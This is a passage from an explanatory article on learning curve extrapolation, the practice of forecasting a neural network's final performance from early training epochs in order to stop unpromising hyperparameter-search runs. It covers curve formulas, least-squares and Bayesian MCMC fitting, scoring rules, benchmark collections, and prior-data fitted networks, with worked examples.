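# Learning curve extrapolation: predicting a model's final performance and stopping training runs early

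## Learning curves, final performance and the two ways to predict it

Learning curve extrapolation is a way to forecast a machine-learning model's final performance from its performance early in training. Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps until the output fits a set of examples. Developers measure performance along the way, often once per epoch (one complete pass through the training examples), and these measurements in order form a learning curve. Most learning curves improve steeply at first and then flatten out, which makes forecasting feasible. Developers mainly use the forecasts to stop runs that look unlikely to end well and give the computing time to other runs.

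### What a learning curve plots

"Learning curve" can refer to two different graphs. One plots performance against training time. The other plots performance against the size of the training set, and each point on it is a separate model trained from scratch. In *The Shape of Learning Curves*, Viering and Loog (2021) reserve "learning curve" for the data-size graph and call the other a "training curve", but they acknowledge that many researchers don't make this distinction, and that this can cause confusion. They trace the idea to the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who reported in 1885 how many repetitions a person needs to memorize increasingly long strings of meaningless syllables. They find the training-time usage already in Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 work on the perceptron, an early neural network.

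*Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (Mohr and van Rijn, 2022) uses clearer labels, calling curves over training time iteration curves and curves over data size observation curves. An iteration curve shows how much a model can learn from repeated passes over the same examples, while each point on an observation curve adds new examples. Stopping a run early is a decision about training time, so "learning curve" will mean an iteration curve from here on.

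The vertical axis can also show different quantities. Training reduces a loss, which measures how far the model's outputs are from the right answers. For classifiers, this is usually the log loss, or cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct class. Training loss is computed on the examples the model trains on, and it can keep falling while the model only memorizes them. Validation loss is computed on examples held out of training. Accuracy is the share of correct answers, so it lies between 0 and 1, while log loss has no upper limit. Log loss can rise while accuracy stays the same, because a model can grow more confident in its mistakes without getting more answers wrong.

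Developers usually want to forecast validation performance, because they use it to choose between models. *NAS-Bench-201* (Dong and Yang, 2020) divides the 60,000 small photographs of the CIFAR-10 data set into the usual three sets, with 25,000 for training, 25,000 for validation and 10,000 for a final test. The test set matters because the best of several thousand validation scores is partly due to luck.

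### Why most of a search goes on losing runs

Before training starts, someone has to choose the hyperparameters, such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model's weights) or the number of layers. One complete choice of hyperparameters and architecture is called a configuration. Nobody can reliably calculate the best configuration in advance, so a hyperparameter search uses compute to train many and keeps only the best one.

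Tuning can take a lot of computing time. *Pre-trained Gaussian Processes for Bayesian Optimization* (2021) reports that PD1, a collection of tuning runs, took roughly 12,000 machine-days for about 50,000 hyperparameter evaluations. That averages almost six hours each, though single runs took anywhere from minutes to days. Searching over architectures has taken even more computing time. *Efficient Evaluation Methods for Neural Architecture Search* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2023) cites an early search on CIFAR-10 that occupied 800 graphics processors for 28 days.

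Many of the losing runs are far worse than the best one. Poor optimizer settings often made PD1 runs diverge, with the loss rising sharply and never recovering. Adriaensen, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, inspected another collection and found tasks on which up to 90% of the curves failed to improve significantly on the untrained network. The share of poor runs varies a lot between tasks. Zimmer, Lindauer and Hutter (2020), in *Auto-Pytorch*, trained the same 2,000 configurations on 35 data sets and found that most did well on some data sets, while good ones were scarce on others. How much stopping runs early can save therefore depends on the task.

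Identifying hopeless runs doesn't take much forecasting, so a forecast is useful only if it also gets the harder cases right, where early performance is misleading. Fredsgaard, Andersen and Schmidt (2026) point out in *ICICLE* that methods such as successive halving, which stop runs based on current performance alone, can stop runs that start slowly but would finish well, and can keep runs that later stall or become unstable.

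"Early stopping" also has two meanings. Traditionally it means ending a run once its validation performance stops improving, often after a fixed number of epochs without improvement. This saves time and helps prevent overfitting, where a model fits the quirks of its training examples and does worse on new ones. The second meaning is ending a run that may well still be improving but is unlikely to beat the best run so far. A run at 70% accuracy and climbing would continue under the first rule, but might be stopped under the second if an earlier run had already reached 90%. Mohr and van Rijn call the second practice "early discarding", but most work on extrapolation calls it early stopping, and this is the meaning relevant to forecasts of final performance.

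### The prediction problem

Let $y_t$ be the performance at training step or epoch $t$. After $T$ epochs, the developer has a partial curve, $y_1, \dots, y_T$, and wants to predict $y_m$, the performance at a later epoch $m$. This epoch is called the horizon and is normally the planned length of the run. Some methods instead predict the best value the run will reach by epoch $m$, which equals $y_m$ unless performance was better at an earlier epoch.

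The simplest forecast is that performance will not change, so $y_m = y_T$. *Empirical Gaussian Processes* (2026) includes this "last observed value" as a baseline. It is a fair baseline because it becomes exact as $T$ approaches $m$. To be worth using, a more elaborate method has to predict better than this baseline early in the run.

A Bayesian method predicts probabilities instead of a single number. Suppose runs on some task come in two kinds. Seventy percent are quick starters, averaging 70% accuracy at epoch 10 and 80% at epoch 50. The other thirty percent are late bloomers, averaging 62% at epoch 10 and 90% at epoch 50. Individual measurements scatter around these averages with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. This description is a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible curves before observing the current run.

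A new run reaches 64% at epoch 10. That is 1.5 standard deviations below the quick starters' average and half a standard deviation above the late bloomers', so the observation is about 2.7 times as likely for a late bloomer as for a quick starter. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the likelihood of the observation and rescales the results to sum to one. The updated, or posterior, probabilities are 46% for a quick starter and 54% for a late bloomer.

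The posterior gives the predictive distribution, the probabilities for the value at epoch 50. Here it has two humps, around 80% and 90%, and a mean of about 85.4%. If the best run so far finished at 85%, the new one has a 53% chance of beating it, up from 34% before the measurement at epoch 10. A developer who stops runs only when that chance falls below, say, 5% would let this one continue, even though its current accuracy is below that of a typical quick starter. Real priors cover a continuum of curve shapes rather than just two, and doing the same update for them is most of the technical difficulty.

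### Bayesian models and trend-based methods

In a Bayesian model, as in the example, someone specifies a prior over curves and then updates it with the partial curve. The forecast usefully includes an estimate of its own uncertainty. But if the prior contains no curve like the real one, the posterior settles on the nearest wrong curve, and Mohr and van Rijn warn that the model can then give a wrong forecast with complete certainty.

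Trend-based methods predict from how earlier runs progressed, without a prior on the shape of the curve. A simple version would find past runs that stood near 64% at epoch 10, average their gains by epoch 50, and add that average to the current run's value. Such a method needs a stock of finished runs that resemble the current one.

Bayesian and trend-based methods overlap, because many Bayesian models also use earlier runs. Mohr and van Rijn classify forecasting evidence by source: the run's own partial curve, curves of other configurations on the same data set, curves from other data sets, and descriptive features of the data sets or configurations. Adriaensen and colleagues used only the run's own partial curve, with a prior they specified by hand. They noted that nearly all earlier probabilistic methods had also drawn on other configurations. *Empirical Gaussian Processes* is closer to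 the trend-based approach. Its model is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions fully defined by a mean function and a covariance function. The model is Bayesian, but its prior comes from historical learning curves. When comparing the performance of a Bayesian method and a trend-based one, the first thing to check is therefore what data each had.

### How to score a forecast

The simplest score is squared error, $(\hat{y}_m - y_m)^2$, where $\hat{y}_m$ is the predicted value. Researchers usually report the mean over many curves, or its square root (RMSE), which is in the same units as the performance measure. If the run in the example finishes at 88%, a forecast of 85.4% has a squared error of about 0.0007 on the 0-to-1 scale. These averages are sensitive to outliers and to the scale of the metric. Adriaensen and colleagues therefore compared methods by their average rank on each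 curve, which avoids the problem but doesn't show how large the differences are.

Unlike squared error, log-likelihood takes a forecast's stated uncertainty into account. It is the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast assigned to the value that occurred. Higher is better, and a confident forecast that turns out wrong scores very low. For an outcome of 88%, the predictive distribution in the example scores 1.68 and the prior alone scores 1.28, so the measurement at epoch 10 improved the forecast. These logarithms can be positive because densities can exceed 1.

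The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is gentler on such misses. With $F$ as the forecast's cumulative distribution function, it is

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \int \left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}[x \ge y_m]\right)^2 dx,$$

where the bracket equals 1 if $x$ is at least the actual value and 0 otherwise. Lower is better, and for a single-number forecast it reduces to the absolute error. In the example it falls from 0.033 under the prior to 0.020 after the update.

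When choosing between runs, their order may matter more than their exact results. Rank correlation measures how well two orderings match, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relation. Zimmer and colleagues found an average Spearman rank correlation of 0.88 between results at 12 epochs and results at 50 across their 35 data sets. This high correlation helps explain why crude stopping rules often work. But it covers all 2,000 configurations, so it can be high because early results separate terrible configurations from decent ones, even if they don't help identify the best of the top ten. In a larger search space, they found that the correlation was quite low on some data sets.

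Regret scores the search as a whole. It is the gap between the best result found so far and the best available. Fredsgaard and colleagues normalize it as

$$r_t = \frac{f_{\max} - f_t}{f_{\max} - f_{\min}},$$

where $f_t$ is the best value found by time $t$, and $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest values on record for the task. If those are 92% and 12% accuracy, a search that has found 88% has a regret of 0.05. Regret is closest to what users care about, but it mixes the quality of the forecasts with the stopping rule and the choice of which configuration to try next. It can also lose its power to discriminate, as Fredsgaard and colleagues concede of their own comparison, where regret was low for both leading methods by the end.

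### The benchmark collections

Computing regret requires knowing the best available result, so researchers mostly use collections of runs already trained to the end. A test replays the recorded curves epoch by epoch, which takes almost no compute. Four collections recur in the literature: PD1, the set from Zimmer and colleagues, the set from Dong and Yang, and TaskSet. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020) built TaskSet in *Using a thousand optimization tasks to learn hyperparameter search strategies* to learn which hyperparameter settings to try first.

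| Collection | What the runs train | Size | Curve length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCBench | Small fully connected networks on tabular data | 2,000 configurations on each of 35 data sets | 50 epochs | Zimmer and colleagues |
| NAS-Bench-201 | Convolutional image classifiers | 15,625 architectures on each of 3 data sets | 200 epochs | Dong and Yang |
| TaskSet | Many kinds of network, from image classifiers to generative models | Over 1,000 tasks, 29 million curves | 50 epochs in a much-used subset of 12 text tasks | Metz and colleagues |
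| PD1 | Larger image, text and protein models | 24 tasks, about 50,000 runs | Varies widely, from 22 to 1,414 epochs on three transformer tasks | *Pre-trained Gaussian Processes for Bayesian Optimization* |

The collections differ in what changes from run to run. NAS-Bench-201 varies the architecture and keeps the training settings fixed, PD1 varies the training settings and keeps the architecture fixed within each task, and LCBench varies both. A method that does well on one collection may not do well on another. The collections are also getting old, and none of the four contains a language model close to current size, though Fredsgaard and colleagues still relied on LCBench, PD1 and TaskSet in November 2026.

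### Where the idea came from

Forecasting of this kind began with the other kind of learning curve, which tracks error against data-set size. In the early 1990s, Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993) had a database of 60,000 handwritten digits at AT&T Bell Laboratories and a new network that would need three weeks to train on all of it. They wanted to know beforehand whether it was worth the time. In *Learning Curves*, they modelled error as a power law in the number of training examples, $l$. Test error is $a + b/l^{\alpha}$ and training error is $a - b/l^{\alpha}$, where $a$ is the error that remains however much data there is. The sum of the two errors is then constant at $2a$, and their difference, $2b/l^{\alpha}$, is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so a few runs on small subsets are enough to estimate all three parameters.

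Cortes and colleagues used three such measurements to predict that the new network's error on the full database would be less than half that of the existing network, LeNet. When they ran the full training, the result agreed well with the prediction. They also explained that choosing the classifier that does best on a small subset can be a mistake because learning curves can cross. In their illustration, the classifier that leads at 10,000 examples is the wrong choice for any database larger than 15,000.

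Mohr and van Rijn credit the first use of the power law for learning curves to this group and to George John and Pat Langley, who apparently arrived at it independently. In 2015, Tobias Domhan and colleagues turned curve formulas into a practical Bayesian forecast for neural networks still in training.

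## Fitting curve formulas to a single run, with and without uncertainty

The power law that Cortes and colleagues fitted to data-set size also describes many curves over training time, as do about a dozen other formulas. Each has a few adjustable parameters, which the forecaster sets so that the formula follows the partial curve. The formula's value at the horizon is the forecast. This method needs no data from other runs, so it works even on the first run of a search. But very different curves can fit the same few points almost equally well, and someone who looks only at the best fit can't tell how far to trust it.

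### The main formulas

For accuracy, the three-parameter power law is

$$y_t = c - a\,t^{-\alpha}.$$

Here $c$ is the ceiling, the accuracy that the run would approach if training never ended, $a$ is the gap between the ceiling and the accuracy at epoch 1, and the exponent $\alpha$ sets how quickly that gap closes. When $\alpha$ is 0.5, quadrupling the number of epochs halves the gap, whether the run goes from 1 epoch to 4 or from 100 to 400. For a loss, which falls during training, the sign in front of $a$ changes and $c$ becomes a floor.

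An exponential curve flattens much sooner. It closes the same fraction of the remaining gap to its final value every epoch, so with a rate $k$ of 0.1, the gap halves about every seven epochs.

The Janoschek, Weibull and Morgan-Mercer-Flodin (MMF) formulas have four parameters: a starting value $b$, a ceiling $c$, a speed $\kappa$ and a shape $\delta$. The curve is steepest at the start if $\delta$ is 1 or less, and S-shaped if $\delta$ is more than 1.

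| Formula | Accuracy at epoch $t$ | What the parameters do |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | $c - a\,t^{-\alpha}$ | $c$ ceiling; $a$ gap at epoch 1; $\alpha$ how fast the gap closes |
| Exponential | $c - a\,e^{-kt}$ | $c$ ceiling; $a$ gap at epoch 0; $k$ share of the gap closed per epoch (roughly, when small) |
| Janoschek | $c - (c-b)\,e^{-\kappa t^{\delta}}$ | $b$ start; $c$ ceiling; $\kappa$ speed; $\delta$ shape |
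| Weibull | $c - (c-b)\,e^{-(\kappa t)^{\delta}}$ | The same, but $1/\kappa$ is the epoch at which 63% of the climb is over |
| MMF | $c - \dfrac{c-b}{1+(\kappa t)^{\delta}}$ | The same, but $1/\kappa$ is the epoch at which half of the climb is over |

Janoschek and Weibull are two ways of writing the same curve, since the Janoschek $\kappa$ is the Weibull $\kappa$ raised to the power $\delta$. MMF takes longer to level off than this curve. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) use MMF to forecast how language models improve during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). They call it a sigmoid and show that late in training it turns into a power law with exponent $\delta$.

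### Choosing a formula

Most comparisons of these formulas use curves over data-set size. Viering and Loog report that the power law with a ceiling often performs best. In the largest study they review, MMF and Weibull beat two other four-parameter formulas once there were enough points to fit. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of such curves, uses those two and a four-parameter power law because they had performed best. In another study in the review, the exponential had the lowest error on 64 of the 86 data sets that at least one formula fitted well, and the power law on 13. But that study scored each formula on the same points used for fitting, and Mohr and van Rijn stress that the formula that best fits the observed points doesn't always best predict later ones.

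There is less evidence on training time. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (McGinness, Pagendam and Offner, 2026) fitted the accuracy curves of six fairly small models on image, text and tabular tasks. An exponential that had to start from zero accuracy at time zero fitted badly. Letting the starting time shift made the fit much better, but a power law still fitted most of the curves best, especially after accuracy had levelled off.

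Khatri and colleagues had the opposite experience with power laws when they trained a language model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours and tried to predict its ceiling from the first half of the run. A power law fitted to hours 1,500 to 50,000 gave a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve every problem. When they started the fit at hour 5,000 instead, the predicted ceiling dropped to 0.74. The run levelled off near 0.65, and the MMF-type curve gave 0.645 from either starting point. This is only one run, but it shows how much a forecast can depend on which early points are left out.

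Several formulas may fit the same data about equally well. *EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) compared formulas on a different kind of learning curve, the scores of AI agents as they work on a task for 12 to 72 hours. When scores were averaged over 134 tasks, an MMF curve starting from zero missed the observed averages by 0.390 points on a 100-point scale, and a Weibull curve by 0.404. Forecasts of the average for hours 6.5 to 12, using only the first 6.5 hours, were also within a point. However, the curves for single tasks had long plateaus, sudden jumps and reversals, and someone deciding whether to stop a training run has only one curve.

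### Least-squares fitting

The standard way to set the parameters is least squares. If $\theta$ stands for all the parameters of a formula $f$, the best fit is the $\theta$ that minimizes

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl(y_t - f(t\mid\theta)\bigr)^2,$$

the sum of squared distances between the observations and the curve. If the measurement noise is Gaussian and equally large at every epoch, this is also the $\theta$ that makes the observations most probable, known as the maximum likelihood estimate.

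A textbook formula gives the best-fitting straight line directly. McGinness and colleagues prove that no such general solution exists for the exponential or the power law, so software has to search for the best parameters. It starts from a guess and uses derivatives to approximate the curve as a linear function of its parameters. It then finds the best fit for that approximation, moves to those parameters and repeats. The Levenberg-Marquardt algorithm, a common choice, takes shorter steps whenever a step fails to reduce the error.

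Plain least squares counts every point equally, which Mohr and van Rijn warn gives the early part of the curve too much weight. The first few epochs are little help in predicting the ceiling, but they can pull the fitted curve away from the later points. To correct for this, *Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning* (2022) gives each point twice the weight of the one before, and Khatri's group drops the first 1,500 GPU-hours, roughly one pass through the data. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found standard regression often insufficient on noisy curves. It removes outliers and then uses least trimmed squares, which ignores the points with the largest errors.

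### A worked example

Suppose a run reaches accuracies of 0.30, 0.55 and 0.675 at epochs 1, 4 and 16. A power law has three parameters, so it can pass exactly through all three points. Because each epoch is four times the previous one, the fit is possible by hand. Accuracy rose by 0.25 and then by 0.125, so the gain halves with every quadrupling of training time. This means $4^{-\alpha} = 0.5$, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. If the gains keep halving, they add up to 0.50 in total, which puts the ceiling at 0.80. The fit is

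$$y_t = 0.80 - 0.50\,t^{-0.5},$$

and it predicts 0.750 at epoch 100.

Now suppose the last measurement had come out 0.01 higher or lower.

| Accuracy at epoch 16 | Exponent $\alpha$ | Ceiling $c$ | Prediction for epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.665 | 0.560 | 0.763 | 0.728 |
| 0.675 | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| 0.685 | 0.444 | 0.843 | 0.773 |

The forecast moves by more than twice the change in the measurement, and the ceiling by about four times as much. An error of 0.01 is common. With 2,000 validation examples, the choice of examples alone gives an accuracy near 0.675 a standard error of about 0.01. If the best run so far had finished at 0.76, a developer following the single best fit would stop this run in the first two cases and continue it in the third.

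The fit doesn't reveal this problem, because all three curves pass exactly through their points. The usual formula for standard errors, given by McGinness and colleagues, divides the remaining squared error by the number of points minus the number of parameters. Here that means dividing zero by zero, so the standard errors are undefined. The choice of curve formula affects the prediction even more than the noise does. An exponential also passes exactly through the original three points, but it has almost flattened out by epoch 16 and predicts 0.677 at epoch 100, not 0.750.

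More points help, but less than one might hope. *Shape-Constrained Bayesian Active Learning of Self-Limiting Saturation Curves* (2026) used twenty noisy points to fit each curve, which rose and then leveled off. Even with the correct formula, the average error in the estimated plateau was 0.038, compared with 0.039 for a flexible method that assumed no formula. Twenty points were too few to estimate the formula's parameters accurately.

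Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, found the same problem in power laws that relate loss to model size and training data. In a synthetic example, two curves both had fitting errors within 1% of the lowest possible, but when extrapolated to 300 times the compute range of the data, they differed by a factor of about 75 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. On four real data sets, curves that fitted at least as well as the standard procedure's fit differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of that spread arose because the standard procedure's search stopped at fits with errors 2% to 180% above the minimum, but the synthetic example shows that a better search can't remove all of it.

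A single best fit is therefore not enough to decide whether to stop the run. The developer needs to know what share of the plausible curves end above the best run so far, and how plausible each curve is.

### A weighted sum of eleven formulas

Domhan, Springenberg and Hutter at the University of Freiburg designed their forecast to answer that question. They described an early version in a short 2014 workshop paper, *Extrapolating Learning Curves of Deep Neural Networks*, and the full method in a 2015 paper, *Speeding up Automatic Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Neural Networks*.

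At first they tried Bayesian model averaging, which gives each formula a probability of being the true one and averages the forecasts accordingly. This often put too much confidence in a single formula that wasn't quite right. Model averaging assumes that one of the candidates is exactly correct, so as points accumulate it settles on the least bad one. Domhan and colleagues concluded that real curves probably don't follow any one of the formulas perfectly, and they added the formulas together instead:

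$$f_{\text{comb}}(t\mid\xi) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, f_k(t\mid\theta_k), \qquad y_t = f_{\text{comb}}(t\mid\xi) + \varepsilon, \quad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2).$$

Each formula $f_k$ has its own parameters $\theta_k$ and a weight $w_k$. The noise $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian, with the same variance $\sigma^2$ at every point. The symbol $\xi$ stands for all the unknowns: the weights $w_k$, the parameters $\theta_k$ and the noise variance $\sigma^2$.

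The 2014 version combined ten formulas and the 2015 version eleven. The eleven include the power law, Janoschek, Weibull, MMF and several less common curves, such as a vapour pressure formula from physics. Together they have 36 parameters, and the weights and noise variance bring the number of unknowns to 48. Some of the formulas overlap, so there are only six distinct families. For rising curves, Janoschek, Weibull and the four-parameter exponential are the same family. The Hill and "log power" formulas are both MMF curves that start at zero, and the three-parameter power law is a special case of the four-parameter one.

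### The prior

With so many unknowns, some combinations fit the partial curve well but then behave implausibly, for example by falling steeply after the last observation. Domhan and colleagues used the prior to exclude many of these combinations. All weights must be positive, and the combined curve must end higher than it began, so any combination with $f_{\text{comb}}(m) \le f_{\text{comb}}(1)$ gets zero probability, where $m$ is the horizon. Otherwise the prior is flat, favouring no parameter value over any other.

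These restrictions are fairly loose. The second one compares only the two ends of the curve, so a curve can rise, peak and decline as long as it ends higher than it starts. Nothing keeps accuracy between 0 and 1 either. Adriaensen and colleagues later objected that the prior puts almost all of its probability on impossible curves, which then have to be ruled out using the observations.

As a side effect, positive weights also keep the combined curve's forecast rising until all of its components have flattened.

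### Sampling the plausible curves

The posterior for $\xi$ is again the prior times the likelihood, rescaled. But the rescaling requires an integral over all 48 unknowns, which nobody can compute exactly.

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids computing the integral. In its simplest form, the program starts at some $\xi$ and proposes a small random change. It accepts any change that makes the product larger. It accepts other changes with a probability equal to the new product divided by the old one, so it sometimes moves to a worse fit. The unknown integral would divide both products, so it cancels out of the ratio. After many steps, the fraction of steps spent in each region of parameter values is close to that region's posterior probability.

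Domhan's group started with each formula at its maximum likelihood fit and gave the formulas equal weights. In the 2014 study, they ran 100 chains of 1,500 steps and discarded the first 500 steps of each because those still depended on the starting point. This left 100,000 samples. Each sample is a complete curve with its own noise level, and the predicted accuracy is the average of the curves at the horizon.

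The same samples give the chance of beating the best run so far, $y_{\text{best}}$:

$$P(y_m \ge y_{\text{best}} \mid y_1,\dots,y_T) \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{y_{\text{best}}-f_{\text{comb}}(m\mid\xi_s)}{\sigma_s}\right)\right].$$

$S$ is the number of samples, and $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Each term in brackets is the chance that a run following curve $s$, plus noise, finishes above $y_{\text{best}}$.

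Suppose there were only three samples, the three power laws from the worked example, each with a noise level of 0.01, and the best run so far had reached 0.76. The curve that reaches 0.728 has about a 0.07% chance of beating that, the one that reaches 0.750 has a 16% chance, and the one that reaches 0.773 has a 90% chance. The average is about 35%, so stopping this run would give up that chance of a new best result, even though the best single fit falls short of 0.76.

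### How good the probabilities were

The 2014 study tested the forecasts on 800 learning curves from two search programs, SMAC and TPE, that had tuned 81 hyperparameters of image classifiers on CIFAR-10. Both programs use earlier results to choose each new configuration. Each training run ended after 25 epochs without progress, or after 285 epochs at most.

On their workshop poster, Domhan and colleagues reported how often the final accuracy fell inside the model's 90% interval, which should contain it nine times out of ten.

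| Share of the curve seen | RMSE of the forecast | Final accuracy inside the interval | Above it | Below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.082 | 43% | 13% | 45% |
| 30% | 0.046 | 49% | 10% | 42% |
| 50% | 0.026 | 62% | 9% | 29% |
| 70% | 0.010 | 80% | 7% | 13% |
| 90% | 0.011 | 91% | 7% | 2% |

The model was badly overconfident early on, when stopping a run saves the most. The workshop paper's own figures are even worse. Only 30% of final accuracies fell inside the interval overall, and the RMSE was 0.25 after 10 epochs and 0.11 after 60.

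Most misses were forecasts that were too high. Domhan and colleagues attributed this to the prior, which didn't properly capture how curves flatten towards the end. They accepted the bias because it does less harm in early stopping. A forecast that is too high wastes some time by letting a poor run continue, while one that is too low can end the best run of the search. Forecasts that were too low were also more common than they should have been. If the interval leaves 5% on each side, only 5% of runs should finish above it, but 13% did when a tenth of the curve was visible.

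The group then replayed the 800 curves as if they were a live search, stopping a run when its chance of beating the best so far fell below 1%. The replay reached the same accuracy with 2.7 times less training. It did not test how estimated results for the stopped runs would affect a real search. SMAC and TPE need a result for every configuration, so a bad estimate could steer them toward worse configurations.

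### The stopping rule

The 2015 method dealt with this by reporting a forecast for each unfinished run. Domhan and colleagues measured each configuration's validation accuracy during training, ten times per epoch for fully connected networks and twice for convolutional ones. Every 30 epochs, the method ran MCMC on the measurements so far and computed the chance that the finished network would beat the best one found. If that chance was above the stopping threshold of 0.05, training continued for another 30 epochs. Otherwise, the method stopped the run and gave the search program the predicted final error, one minus the average predicted accuracy, in place of the real one.

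The first run always finishes because there is no earlier record to compare it with. The threshold matters more as the search goes on, since a better record makes new runs easier to rule out. Forecasting didn't delay training, because MCMC ran on CPU cores while the GPU kept training the network.

The 30-epoch interval limits how much training the rule can save. The fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 could train for up to 285 epochs, so stopping every run at the first check would have cut training by a factor of 9.5. The small convolutional networks had a maximum of 100 epochs, so the factor was at most about 3.3.

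### What it saved

The 2015 experiments used three image data sets: CIFAR-10 (ten categories), the similar CIFAR-100 (100 categories), and MNIST (handwritten digits). For the fully connected networks, the group first converted the CIFAR-10 images into a fixed set of features, which reduced the compute needed for training.

| Networks and data | Size of the test | Result with the stopping rule |
|---|---|---|
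| Fully connected, preprocessed CIFAR-10 | 100 networks per search, 5 searches per search program | Average search time fell from 40 to 18 hours |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 500 networks per search, 10 searches | 1% validation error in about 60% of the time |
| Small convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 150 networks per search, 10 searches per search program | Same validation error at least twice as fast with SMAC |
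| Small convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 150 networks per search, 10 searches | Same validation error almost twice as fast |
| Large convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 100 networks, 1 search | About 8 days on four graphics processors, against an estimated 20 or more |

The evidence for a roughly twofold saving on the smaller networks is good. The group repeated each search with and without the rule, and the saving on preprocessed CIFAR-10 appeared with both SMAC and TPE, which work quite differently. The search space was also large, with 52 hyperparameters for the fully connected networks. Stopping runs early didn't noticeably harm the final result. On CIFAR-10, the best small convolutional network that SMAC found had a test error of 17.20% with the rule and 17.47% without it. On CIFAR-100, the errors were 41.90% and 42.21%.

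The large-network result is weaker evidence. Each configuration took 6 to 12 hours to train, so the group ran only one search and estimated how long it would have taken without early stopping. The search found a network with 8.81% test error, slightly better than the previous best of 9.08% without data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images). But without a comparison run, it's impossible to tell how much the stopping rule contributed.

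These comparisons were all with searches that trained every network to the end. They show that the rule is better than never stopping early, but they don't test it against cruder stopping methods that don't use a probabilistic forecast.

### Simpler versions and later tests

Later work mostly used fewer formulas. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness Of Early Discarding After One Epoch* (2024) tested a variant that uses only MMF and runs MCMC starting from a Levenberg-Marquardt fit. The variant drops a run when the probability that it will finish behind the current best exceeds an adjustable threshold. *Cost-aware Stopping and Benchmarking for Evolutionary Optimization* (2026) still uses a weighted sum, with four formulas and weights that add up to one. It applies this to evolutionary search, which improves a population of candidate solutions over many generations, and forecasts the best result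 only one generation ahead.

Fitting a formula to one run has also become a baseline for other methods. *Empirical Gaussian Processes*, which learns its prior from past curves, clearly outperformed power-law extrapolation on LCBench, especially when little of the curve was visible. The comparison is uneven because the power law was fitted only to the run's own points.

Adriaensen and colleagues compared the original 2015 method with a version that used only three formulas and a narrower prior that kept accuracy between 0 and 1. They ran both with MCMC on real curves. The original did clearly worse on LCBench, TaskSet and PD1. It did better on NAS-Bench-201 when little of the curve was visible, which suggests that its looser prior covered some shapes the narrower one missed, though neither covers every shape real curves take. Adding more formulas brought no significant gain in accuracy and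 made MCMC slower and less stable. Even with three formulas, MCMC at the 2015 sampling settings took about 54 seconds per forecast on a single processor, which is slow for a check after every epoch. The group replaced MCMC with a trained network that takes less than a tenth of a second.

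## Bayesian prediction by a network trained on simulated curves

MCMC is slow partly because it starts from scratch on every partial curve. Checking a 50-epoch run after each epoch takes about fifty separate rounds of sampling, even though the prior never changes. A prior-data fitted network (PFN) does the slow computation once, in advance, by training on data sets simulated from the prior. The network is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models. Once trained, it turns a partial curve into a predictive distribution in one forward pass through its layers.

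*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced PFNs as a general tool for prediction from small data sets. Two years later, Adriaensen and colleagues built LC-PFN, the version for learning curves.

### Learning Bayes' rule from examples

Training repeats four steps over millions of simulated curves:

1. Draw a complete curve from the prior, including measurement noise.
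2. Cut it at a random epoch $T$.
3. Give the network the points up to $T$ and have it assign probabilities to the values at later epochs.
4. Compare these probabilities with the hidden part of the curve, and adjust the network's weights to lower the cross-entropy loss, treating each hidden value as the correct class.

Nobody has to calculate a posterior, because the simulated curve already contains the right answer.

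The earlier example of quick starters and late bloomers shows why this leads to Bayesian prediction. Out of a million curves simulated from that prior, about 49,000 would be within half a percentage point of 64% accuracy at epoch 10. About 53% of those would finish above 85%, the same probability that Bayes' rule gave. The network can't distinguish the curves that will from those that won't, so it minimizes its average loss on this question by always giving "above 85%" a probability of 0.53. That loss is 0.691, compared with 0.767 for a probability of 0.34, which ignores the measurement at epoch 10, and 0.875 for an overconfident 0.80.

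The general argument is short. Divide the possible values at a later epoch into bins. Let $p_b$ be the true predictive probability of bin $b$ given the partial curve, and $q_b$ the network's probability. The expected loss is

$$-\sum_b p_b \log q_b = -\sum_b p_b \log p_b + \sum_b p_b \log \frac{p_b}{q_b}.$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the network, so training can't change it. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far $q$ is from $p$. It is never negative, and is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Lowering the loss therefore brings $q$ closer to the true predictive distribution $p$, on average over partial curves from the prior.

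This method needs only samples from the prior, while MCMC also needs a way to calculate how probable each set of parameters is, up to a constant factor. Müller and colleagues checked the approximation on Gaussian processes with known settings, where a formula gives the exact answer. The network's means and confidence intervals were almost identical to the exact ones.

The argument gives less assurance about real curves. Training only approaches the lowest possible loss, and since that loss is an average over the prior, training does little to make the network accurate on curves the prior rarely produces. *Position* (Müller, Reuter and colleagues, 2025), which argues for wider use of PFNs, acknowledges that a PFN can be inaccurate even on data its prior covers, and that nobody fully understands when this happens. *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Nagler, 2023) argues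 that PFNs are better understood without Bayesian theory, as predictors tuned in advance. Their predictions become less variable with more observations, but a systematic error can remain.

### LC-PFN's prior

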